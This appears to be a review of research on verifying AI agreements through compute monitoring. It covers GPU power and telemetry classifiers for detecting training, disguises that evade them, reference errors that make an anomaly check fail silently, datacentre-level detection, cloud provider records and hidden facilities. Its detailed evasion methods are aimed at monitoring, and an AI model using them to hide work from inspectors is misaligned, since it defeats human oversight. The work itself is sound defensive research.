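Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on GPUs ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 datacentre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs. They divided the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window, and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

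The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It had a recall of 98.9% for training and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Its accuracy was at least 99.4% on GPU models that were missing from its training data.

At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a continuously monitored GPU doing only permitted work would raise about 88 false alarms a day, out of 2,880 windows. An inspector could investigate only after several alarms in a row. Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs from GPU models in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-positive rate, unless they judged whole runs in one case and separate windows in the other.

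Disguises lowered accuracy most when the classifier had not been trained on them. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. They then left one family at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% when the average included those designed with access. The classifier detected the two families designed with access 87% and 43% of the time on average. It detected every family once it had been trained on examples of that family. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to disguise, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, probably because communication between the GPUs also left traces.

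Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of the current in an H200's power cable while the chip ran 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training accounted for 510 of the recordings, inference for 170 and other work for 250. A two-stage random forest first separated AI from other work, then training from inference. It correctly classified 97% of recordings of models that were not in its training data. Always choosing the most common class would have been correct for 55%.

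A slower probe would have been enough. Almost all the useful variation was below 20,000 cycles a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp still got about 95% accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 readings a second.

Some features of the test made recognition easier. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, and each workload ran alone in a continuous loop. The inference recordings also covered only prompt processing, not text generation, which is a large part of what a chatbot does.

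Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings with four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after adding examples of the other three to its training data. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a separate test for the brief dip during a weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. They set that test's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so the lack of added false alarms there does not show how the test would perform on new work.

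Kimpson later used their data and method to build two classifiers and tested them on new recordings from an H200. The classifier that had learned from examples of disguised training flagged every window in which a model was reading prompts as training. The one built without those examples flagged only 2.4% of these windows, but it completely missed one hidden training run. Some of the errors may be due to Kimpson's equipment and sampling rate, which differed from theirs, but learning from examples of more disguises can evidently make a classifier mistake permitted work for training.

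### A signature check that learns only the declared work

An inspector cannot collect examples of every disguise in advance. Kimpson therefore tested a signature check, which learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. Other researchers had proposed this, but Kimpson found no earlier test of it with outside sensors.

The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. The check has these steps:

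1. The operator declares every kind of work that the GPU will do.
2. The inspector records the GPU's current during each kind of declared work.
3. A program learns from some of these recordings. It assigns a score to every five-second window, and the score is higher the more unusual the window is.
4. The inspector uses separate recordings of declared work to choose a threshold that 95% of their windows fall below.
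5. During monitoring, a new window begins every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold, and ends after five in a row score below it.

The recordings in steps 3 and 4 together make up the reference. The program in step 3 is an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the windows at random. A window that is separated from the rest after only a few divisions is unusual and gets a high score.

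For the main test, Kimpson trained a small language model with 168 million parameters and hid 192 training episodes inside declared inference during one day of recordings. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The check detected all 188 episodes that the recordings didn't cut short, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weak evidence because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for only about 28 minutes. The check raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but this is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The test day included no declared prompt reading.

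The 188 episodes also used only one kind of disguise. Kimpson tested the other kinds in separate recordings, where the check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detected but calculated the median delay from the other 141.

The scores for declared and undeclared work were close together. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold was 0.629. A modest change in the declared work could therefore cause false alarms, and raising the threshold slightly could let training go undetected.

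### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on a correct reference. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways and distinguished loud failures, which raise false alarms during declared work, from silent failures, which miss training without raising false alarms. In the table, "learning" means the recordings the program learns from, and "threshold" means the recordings used to set the threshold.

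| Change to the reference | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Only text generation in both the learning and the threshold recordings | In alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time | Loud |
| Only text generation in the learning recordings, but idling added to the threshold recordings | Missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work | Silent |
| A little training in the threshold recordings | Missed one hidden run completely | Silent |
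| Training as 7% of the learning recordings | Missed an ordinary training run completely | Silent |

The first failure is a nuisance, but the inspector would notice that an alarm goes off whenever the GPU is idle, and could add the missing recordings.

The second can happen even if everyone is honest. The program has not learned what idling looks like, so it gives idle windows high scores. The threshold then has to rise until most idle windows fall below it. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786, and the hidden training scored below that.

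A small amount of training in the recordings used to set the threshold has a similar effect. The threshold is set so that the highest-scoring 5% of windows fall above it, which is about 17 of 340 windows of declared work. Adding 18 training windows brings the total to 358, and 5% of that is about 18. The training windows fill almost all of those places, so the threshold rises into the range of their scores. With the threshold at that level, the check missed every window of the hidden run whose signature was closest to declared work.

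If the recordings the program learns from include AI training, the program treats that training as normal and gives it low scores, so the threshold does not have to change.

An inspector can test for silent failures by running known training as a positive control. With a good reference, the check flagged 100% of windows from ordinary training. With the reference learned from recordings that lacked idling, it flagged only 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the problem.

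A positive control can also give false reassurance. When training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, the check still flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run. Kimpson concludes that the control should resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work does. This is hard to achieve because the inspector doesn't know what the operator might hide.

The inspector should also ensure that the operator cannot train during the reference recordings, and should record on several days. In a rough test, a reference from four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of windows from the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of windows from the rest of the same run.

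An alarm shows that the GPU did something unlike the declared work, but not necessarily that it trained a model. The check was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, which is correct because it tests only whether the work matches the declaration. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, where the inspector asks for an explanation and the operator may have a legitimate one.

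### A simulated datacentre

Kimpson and colleagues studied whether one meter on a datacentre's power supply could detect a large training run from the rhythm of its power draw, because a probe on every GPU would be hard to install in a facility with tens of thousands of them. They had no suitable recordings, so they adapted a model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) and wrote their own model of inference.

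In the simulation, one large training run accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, with eight smaller training and fine-tuning runs in the background. In a comparison case, inference replaced the large run. The training rhythm was between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second and could drift because all the GPUs wait for the slowest one, whose speed varies.

The detector divides a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second frames. It measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency, then searches for a path across the frames that is strong and changes frequency slowly. The best path's score is

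V = (S − D) ÷ N

where N is the number of frames. S is the sum, over the frames, of the natural logarithm of the path's strength relative to the typical strength in that frame. D is the total change in frequency, counted in steps of 0.0625 cycles a second. If the path were 7.4 times as strong as usual in every frame and moved one step in half of them, its score would be about 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The alarm threshold was about 0.91.

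At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler method that looked for one fixed frequency found 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

Only one of eight kinds of disguise greatly reduced detection. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute records, but the researchers still detected 87% of these runs when they combined the results over a whole day. This day-long test produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

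A simple meter is sufficient if it responds quickly enough. Detection required at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%, because averaging over a full cycle removes most of a once-a-second rhythm. Existing datacentre records may be too coarse. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes rack power supplies that average their readings over one second and a monitoring system that then records a value every few seconds.

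Operators may also remove the rhythm for reasons unrelated to inspection, such as protecting the grid from large power swings. On the cluster in that paper, power-smoothing software completely removed the pulses that training produces. Kimpson and colleagues suggest an inspector could place a meter between the chips and any equipment that smooths their power. That would not help on this cluster, because the smoothing happens on the GPUs themselves.

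A regular rhythm also does not prove that a load is training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads, including a power controller that switched up and down, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and a non-AI program with a cycle like training's. Three classifiers labelled each of these as training in at least 97% of cases. Another of the five loads ran every step of training but discarded the weight updates. Its power record matched that of real training, so no detector using only that record could tell the two apart.

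### What nobody has measured yet

None of the four studies tested a detector on a real large-scale training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the two probe studies used one GPU each. Results from single chips may not carry over to a facility. Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100 and found that the training rhythm changed its power by only about 0.4%, because it did not have to wait for other chips. Their simulation assumes that power drops by roughly 30% during each pause, less than the 80% that *EasyRider* gives for an H100, so it may understate the swing in some facilities. But the simulated inference has not been compared with real recordings, and regular inference could cause false alarms that the 1% rate does not include.

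Data from real facilities is scarce because operators rarely publish detailed power records. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents about how datacentres and similar loads behave on the grid, and found that almost all simulations of workload-driven power swings used artificial load profiles or ones derived from computer activity. All the measured results in the four studies come from NVIDIA GPUs, so they are not direct evidence about Google's TPUs or chips from AMD and Huawei.

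The declared work was much simpler than that of a commercial service. Kimpson's reference covered one small model, while a cloud company may serve dozens of models to customers whose demand changes by the hour. The company's reference would have to include every kind of work, and nobody has measured how much the recording effort or the number of false alarms would grow.

All four studies aim to detect training and treat inference as permitted work. Kimpson's check still flagged every window of prompt reading when prompt reading was left out of the reference, so current measurements can reveal some undeclared inference. But none of the studies tested whether such measurements could identify an undeclared agent among other programs that use the same model.

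## Whether compute monitoring meets the same limits

Searches of networks and laptops often fail because software is easy to change. An analyst can write an agent in an afternoon, and changing one setting can send its model calls to a service that no catalog lists. Supporters of compute monitoring argue that an inspector who monitors chips would not have to keep up with every new program, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, a large data center uses as much electricity as a town, and disguising training takes extra resources.

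A sceptic would reply that compute monitoring has the same problems. Different workloads can produce the same readings, the readings are of little use without an honest record to compare them with, and they don't cover computers outside the monitored sites.

### Few chips, high power, costly disguises

AI chip production is concentrated in a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. So inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from a handful of factories to its datacentre.

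Chips that companies have already sold are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on the largest AI datacentres. It traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the sites of far fewer chips, about 3 million (15% of the total), although it was looking only for large sites.

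High power use limits where anyone can build data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, compares the 700 watts that one H100 GPU draws to the consumption of an average American home. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90% of the UK's. But power use alone does not show what a site does, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 such mines in the US with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

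The best evidence that compute is easier to monitor is that disguising a workload adds substantial overhead, while rerouting an agent's model calls adds almost none. In the study with the simulated datacentre, Kimpson and colleagues also trained a small language model on a real GPU to measure this overhead. The disguise that hid training best did not slow the GPU, but the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. With a less effective version, it needed 267% more. They add that the four disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests reduced the chip's throughput by between 28% and 69%. If the 93% figure held at large scale, a three-month training run would take almost six months.

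However, the model had only 30 million parameters, and nobody has repeated the measurement on a frontier model. Power-smoothing equipment can also hide training without slowing it, though the operator has to buy and maintain the equipment. The argument also applies only to training. If an agreement permits inference, an undeclared agent doesn't need to disguise its model calls, because they are all inference.

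### Twins on a chip

Like programs on a laptop, different workloads on a chip can be twins. In their study of what power records can rule out, Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling. The inspector's meter measures only P.

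Suppose a chip draws 400 watts, using 300 for operations and 100 for everything else. The same power record would fit 300 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 600 trillion at half a picojoule each.

Kimpson and colleagues use this relationship to calculate how much hidden work a power record cannot exclude. If the inspector knows P₀ exactly, the energy limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

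H = u(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₂

Here u is the share of capacity that declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per operation that this work could plausibly need, and r₂ is the lowest energy per operation for hidden work. If declared work uses half the capacity at between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules per operation, and hidden work needs only 0.5, then H is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. More declared work can conceal more hidden work, but it also leaves less time to run it, which sets a second limit.

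Kimpson and colleagues could hide at least 41% of an A100's capacity by arranging its work so that the total energy used matched that of honest work.

Twins can also do different kinds of work, as with real training and the simulated load that discarded its weight updates. A power record contains no host name to tell them apart, so the inspector needs other information, for example from re-running the declared work or comparing the readings with recordings of it. Both methods depend on the operator's declaration.

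### An approved chatbot and an undeclared agent

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers for an approved chatbot, and a developer connects an unapproved agent to the same model. No published study appears to have tested whether chip or power measurements could reveal the agent. The answer below is therefore inferred from measurements made for other purposes.

Monitoring the chip during a single model call would almost certainly not reveal an undeclared agent. Given the same model, settings and text, the chip does essentially the same calculations regardless of who sent the text, what happens to the reply, or whether the agent is on the company's list. For example, a chatbot user who pastes in an error log and asks which command to run next could produce the same calculations as an agent's call.

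Over many calls, an agent's pattern of GPU use could differ from that of ordinary chat. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes coding-agent conversations that began with tens of thousands of tokens, which a GPU would probably take longer to process than a typical chat question. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of ten agent applications. In five of them, tools and other components outside the model took most of the time or about as much as the model did. Records from commercial services also showed sessions waiting minutes to hours between steps. A GPU that served one agent might therefore alternate between processing long prompts, generating short replies and sitting idle, a pattern an inspector could perhaps recognise.

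Energy use alone does not reliably distinguish agents from other uses of a model. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a coding agent running alone used 58.4 joules per output token, about 63 times as much as a server handling 16 requests a second. But part of the gap arose because the agent had the hardware to itself, while the server processed many requests together. An inspector with only a power meter also could not calculate energy per token without knowing how many tokens the model had produced. *KAIROS* (2026) cites a finding that agents use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a single exchange with a model, but a chatbot with a thousand users could easily use as much.

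On a shared server, compute monitoring probably couldn't distinguish an agent's requests from the others. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the GPU processes a constantly changing mix of them. Much of an agent's distinctive activity also happens outside the GPU. Chang and colleagues found that an agent's sandbox could need up to 28 gigabytes of memory per session, but sandboxes rely mainly on CPUs and can run on a different machine from the model.

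More detailed measurements might help, but they can slow the work down. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that uses counters inside the GPU to distinguish families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. It adds at least 1,200% overhead, so the work takes at least 13 times as long. Two uses of the same model would probably be harder to tell apart than those families. The company could learn more from the model server's request log, if there is one, because the agent's requests would normally list its tools.

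### What a cloud provider can see

A company that rents out chips knows things about its customers that it couldn't learn by metering their usage. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments use these compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would keep records, check customers' claims and cut off customers who broke the rules.

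| Record | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Who rented the chips | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | It does not show what the chips did |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Probably whether the work was large-scale training or inference | Customers can change their work to avoid recognition, probably at a cost in speed |
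| How busy each chip and its memory were | The same, in more detail | Only some providers collect it |
| Code, data and model settings | Which model ran, and on what data | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

Billing records are especially useful because they are very hard for customers to alter. A customer who rents eight GPUs for 30 days has 5,760 GPU-hours, far too few to train a frontier model. But eight GPUs are enough to run many smaller models, and the bill would be the same whether the customer ran a chatbot or an agent.

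The records also identify only the compute provider's direct customer. Heim and colleagues leave ready-made model services out of their proposal. If an analyst's script calls such a service, the compute provider would see the model provider as its customer, and only the model provider would have a record of the analyst.

Privacy commitments explain the last row of the table. Providers design their services so that they cannot normally read customers' code and data, and Heim and colleagues want monitoring to work without changing this. They warn that even technical readings can sometimes reveal details of a customer's data. A possible solution is confidential computing, in which protected hardware runs an agreed program on secret data and signs the result. A customer could use it to prove one fact about a model without revealing anything else, but this depends on hardware whose protections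 people have often broken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

False alarms also matter more when a provider reports its own customers. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but caution that a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider checked 1,000 honest customers and misjudged 5% of them, it would report 50 by mistake. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to set a higher alarm threshold than a regulator would, to avoid accusing legitimate customers. Providers would then miss more training. A customer can also divide a large job among several providers, and regulators could then reconstruct it only if every provider had classified its part correctly.

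*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to keep evidence without reading it immediately. Devices on every cable between a datacentre and the outside world would record hashes of the data passing through. An auditor could later demand some of the original data, use the hashes to check that nobody had changed it, and have a secure facility test whether it complied with the rules. In principle, that test could look for an agent's tool lists, which would mean examining prompts, as a decrypting company proxy does, but under tighter control.

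### Facilities that nobody has declared

A provider's records cover only the sites it runs. Baker and colleagues distinguish the search for undeclared work on known chips from the search for undeclared chips, and point out that a rational violator would exploit whichever search was weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden sites is the first task to become impractical. They compare sites of three sizes, measured by the number of H100 GPUs that would provide the same computing power.

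| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that looks for datacentres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every datacentre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

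Smaller sites are also much more common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacentres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspector looking for a hidden site of 100 GPUs would also have to consider the millions of ordinary commercial buildings that use a similar amount of electricity. Even a very accurate search would therefore produce mostly false alarms.

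Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through news reports and satellite images, then studying them using building permits and company disclosures. Its results show that outsiders can find many large sites, but they don't show how well outsiders could find a site whose owner tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if concealed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large underwater datacentre might remain completely hidden while operating, but that observers would be much more likely to notice its construction or maintenance. Large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, which are far easier underground than underwater.

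Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. Their main proposal has six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on many people working on a large model. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254. Any of them might report a violation, whereas an undeclared agent on a company laptop may involve only one person.

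As with searches of a company's own computers, extra layers of monitoring help less if they miss the same things. A small site employs fewer people, needs fewer chips and uses less power, so several layers would probably miss it. Six layers are therefore likely to help least with the sites that are hardest to find.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often replace them. Such access is a good substitute at known datacentres, but inspectors would first need a tip-off, a sales record or a suspicious image to locate an unknown one.

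### Networks and datacentres compared

| | Networks | Datacentres |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Did a machine contact a known AI service? | Did these chips train a model or depart from their declared work? |
| Honest reference needed | A current catalog, and an accurate list of approved AI | Recordings of declared work, and a complete list of sites |
| Who controls the sensor | Usually the company that wants the answer | The operator, unless an inspector installs and protects a separate sensor |
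| Smallest detectable case | One connection to a listed service | One GPU with a probe on its cable, or a site of about 10,000 H100s in satellite images |
| Outside view | Local models, unlisted relays, suppliers' servers, unmanaged devices | Hidden sites, small clusters, ordinary computers, the purpose of inference |

Compute monitoring most closely resembles detection in networks and software supply chains in its need for a trustworthy reference, but this need is a more serious problem in datacentres. People who maintain a catalog of AI services normally want it to be complete, but an inspector has to record declared work on the operator's own chips. The operator may benefit if that recording is wrong.

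The greatest difference is scale. Someone can replace an unlisted relay in minutes, but a 10-megawatt building takes months or years to build, and its suppliers and neighbours may notice it. Compute monitoring is a poor way to find undeclared agents, but this difference makes it a promising way to detect large training runs, although researchers have not yet tested it on one.

A single agent uses very little of a datacentre's electricity. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, a coding task used 2,989 kilojoules, or about 0.83 kilowatt-hours. An agent completing one such task every hour at a 10-megawatt site would use less than 0.01% of the site's electricity, and about 600 such agents would have to run at once to use 5%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within the margins of error of physical sensors.

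### Small models on ordinary computers

Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their proposal to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because monitoring smaller amounts of computing would intrude on ordinary people's computers and give governments more room to overreach. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposed treaty would monitor much smaller clusters, from 16 H100s upward. That threshold is about 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably find, so inspectors would depend on declarations and sales records for almost all clusters between those two sizes.

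A local model on an employee's laptop falls below even that threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis, and expect better algorithms and hardware to reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. A threshold that covers all dangerous models today may therefore miss some later unless governments lower it. A lower threshold would cover more sites that are hard to find.

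Chip telemetry can work on a small computer. Rahman and Tajdari tested a laptop GPU and two other consumer GPUs, although classifiers trained on only one of these often did worse than chance on datacentre chips. But a company would need software on the laptop to collect the readings, and the same software could look for a local model's files and processes, which are more informative than the chip's power draw. If it found none, a busy GPU would be weak evidence of a local model, because the employee might be editing a video or playing a game.
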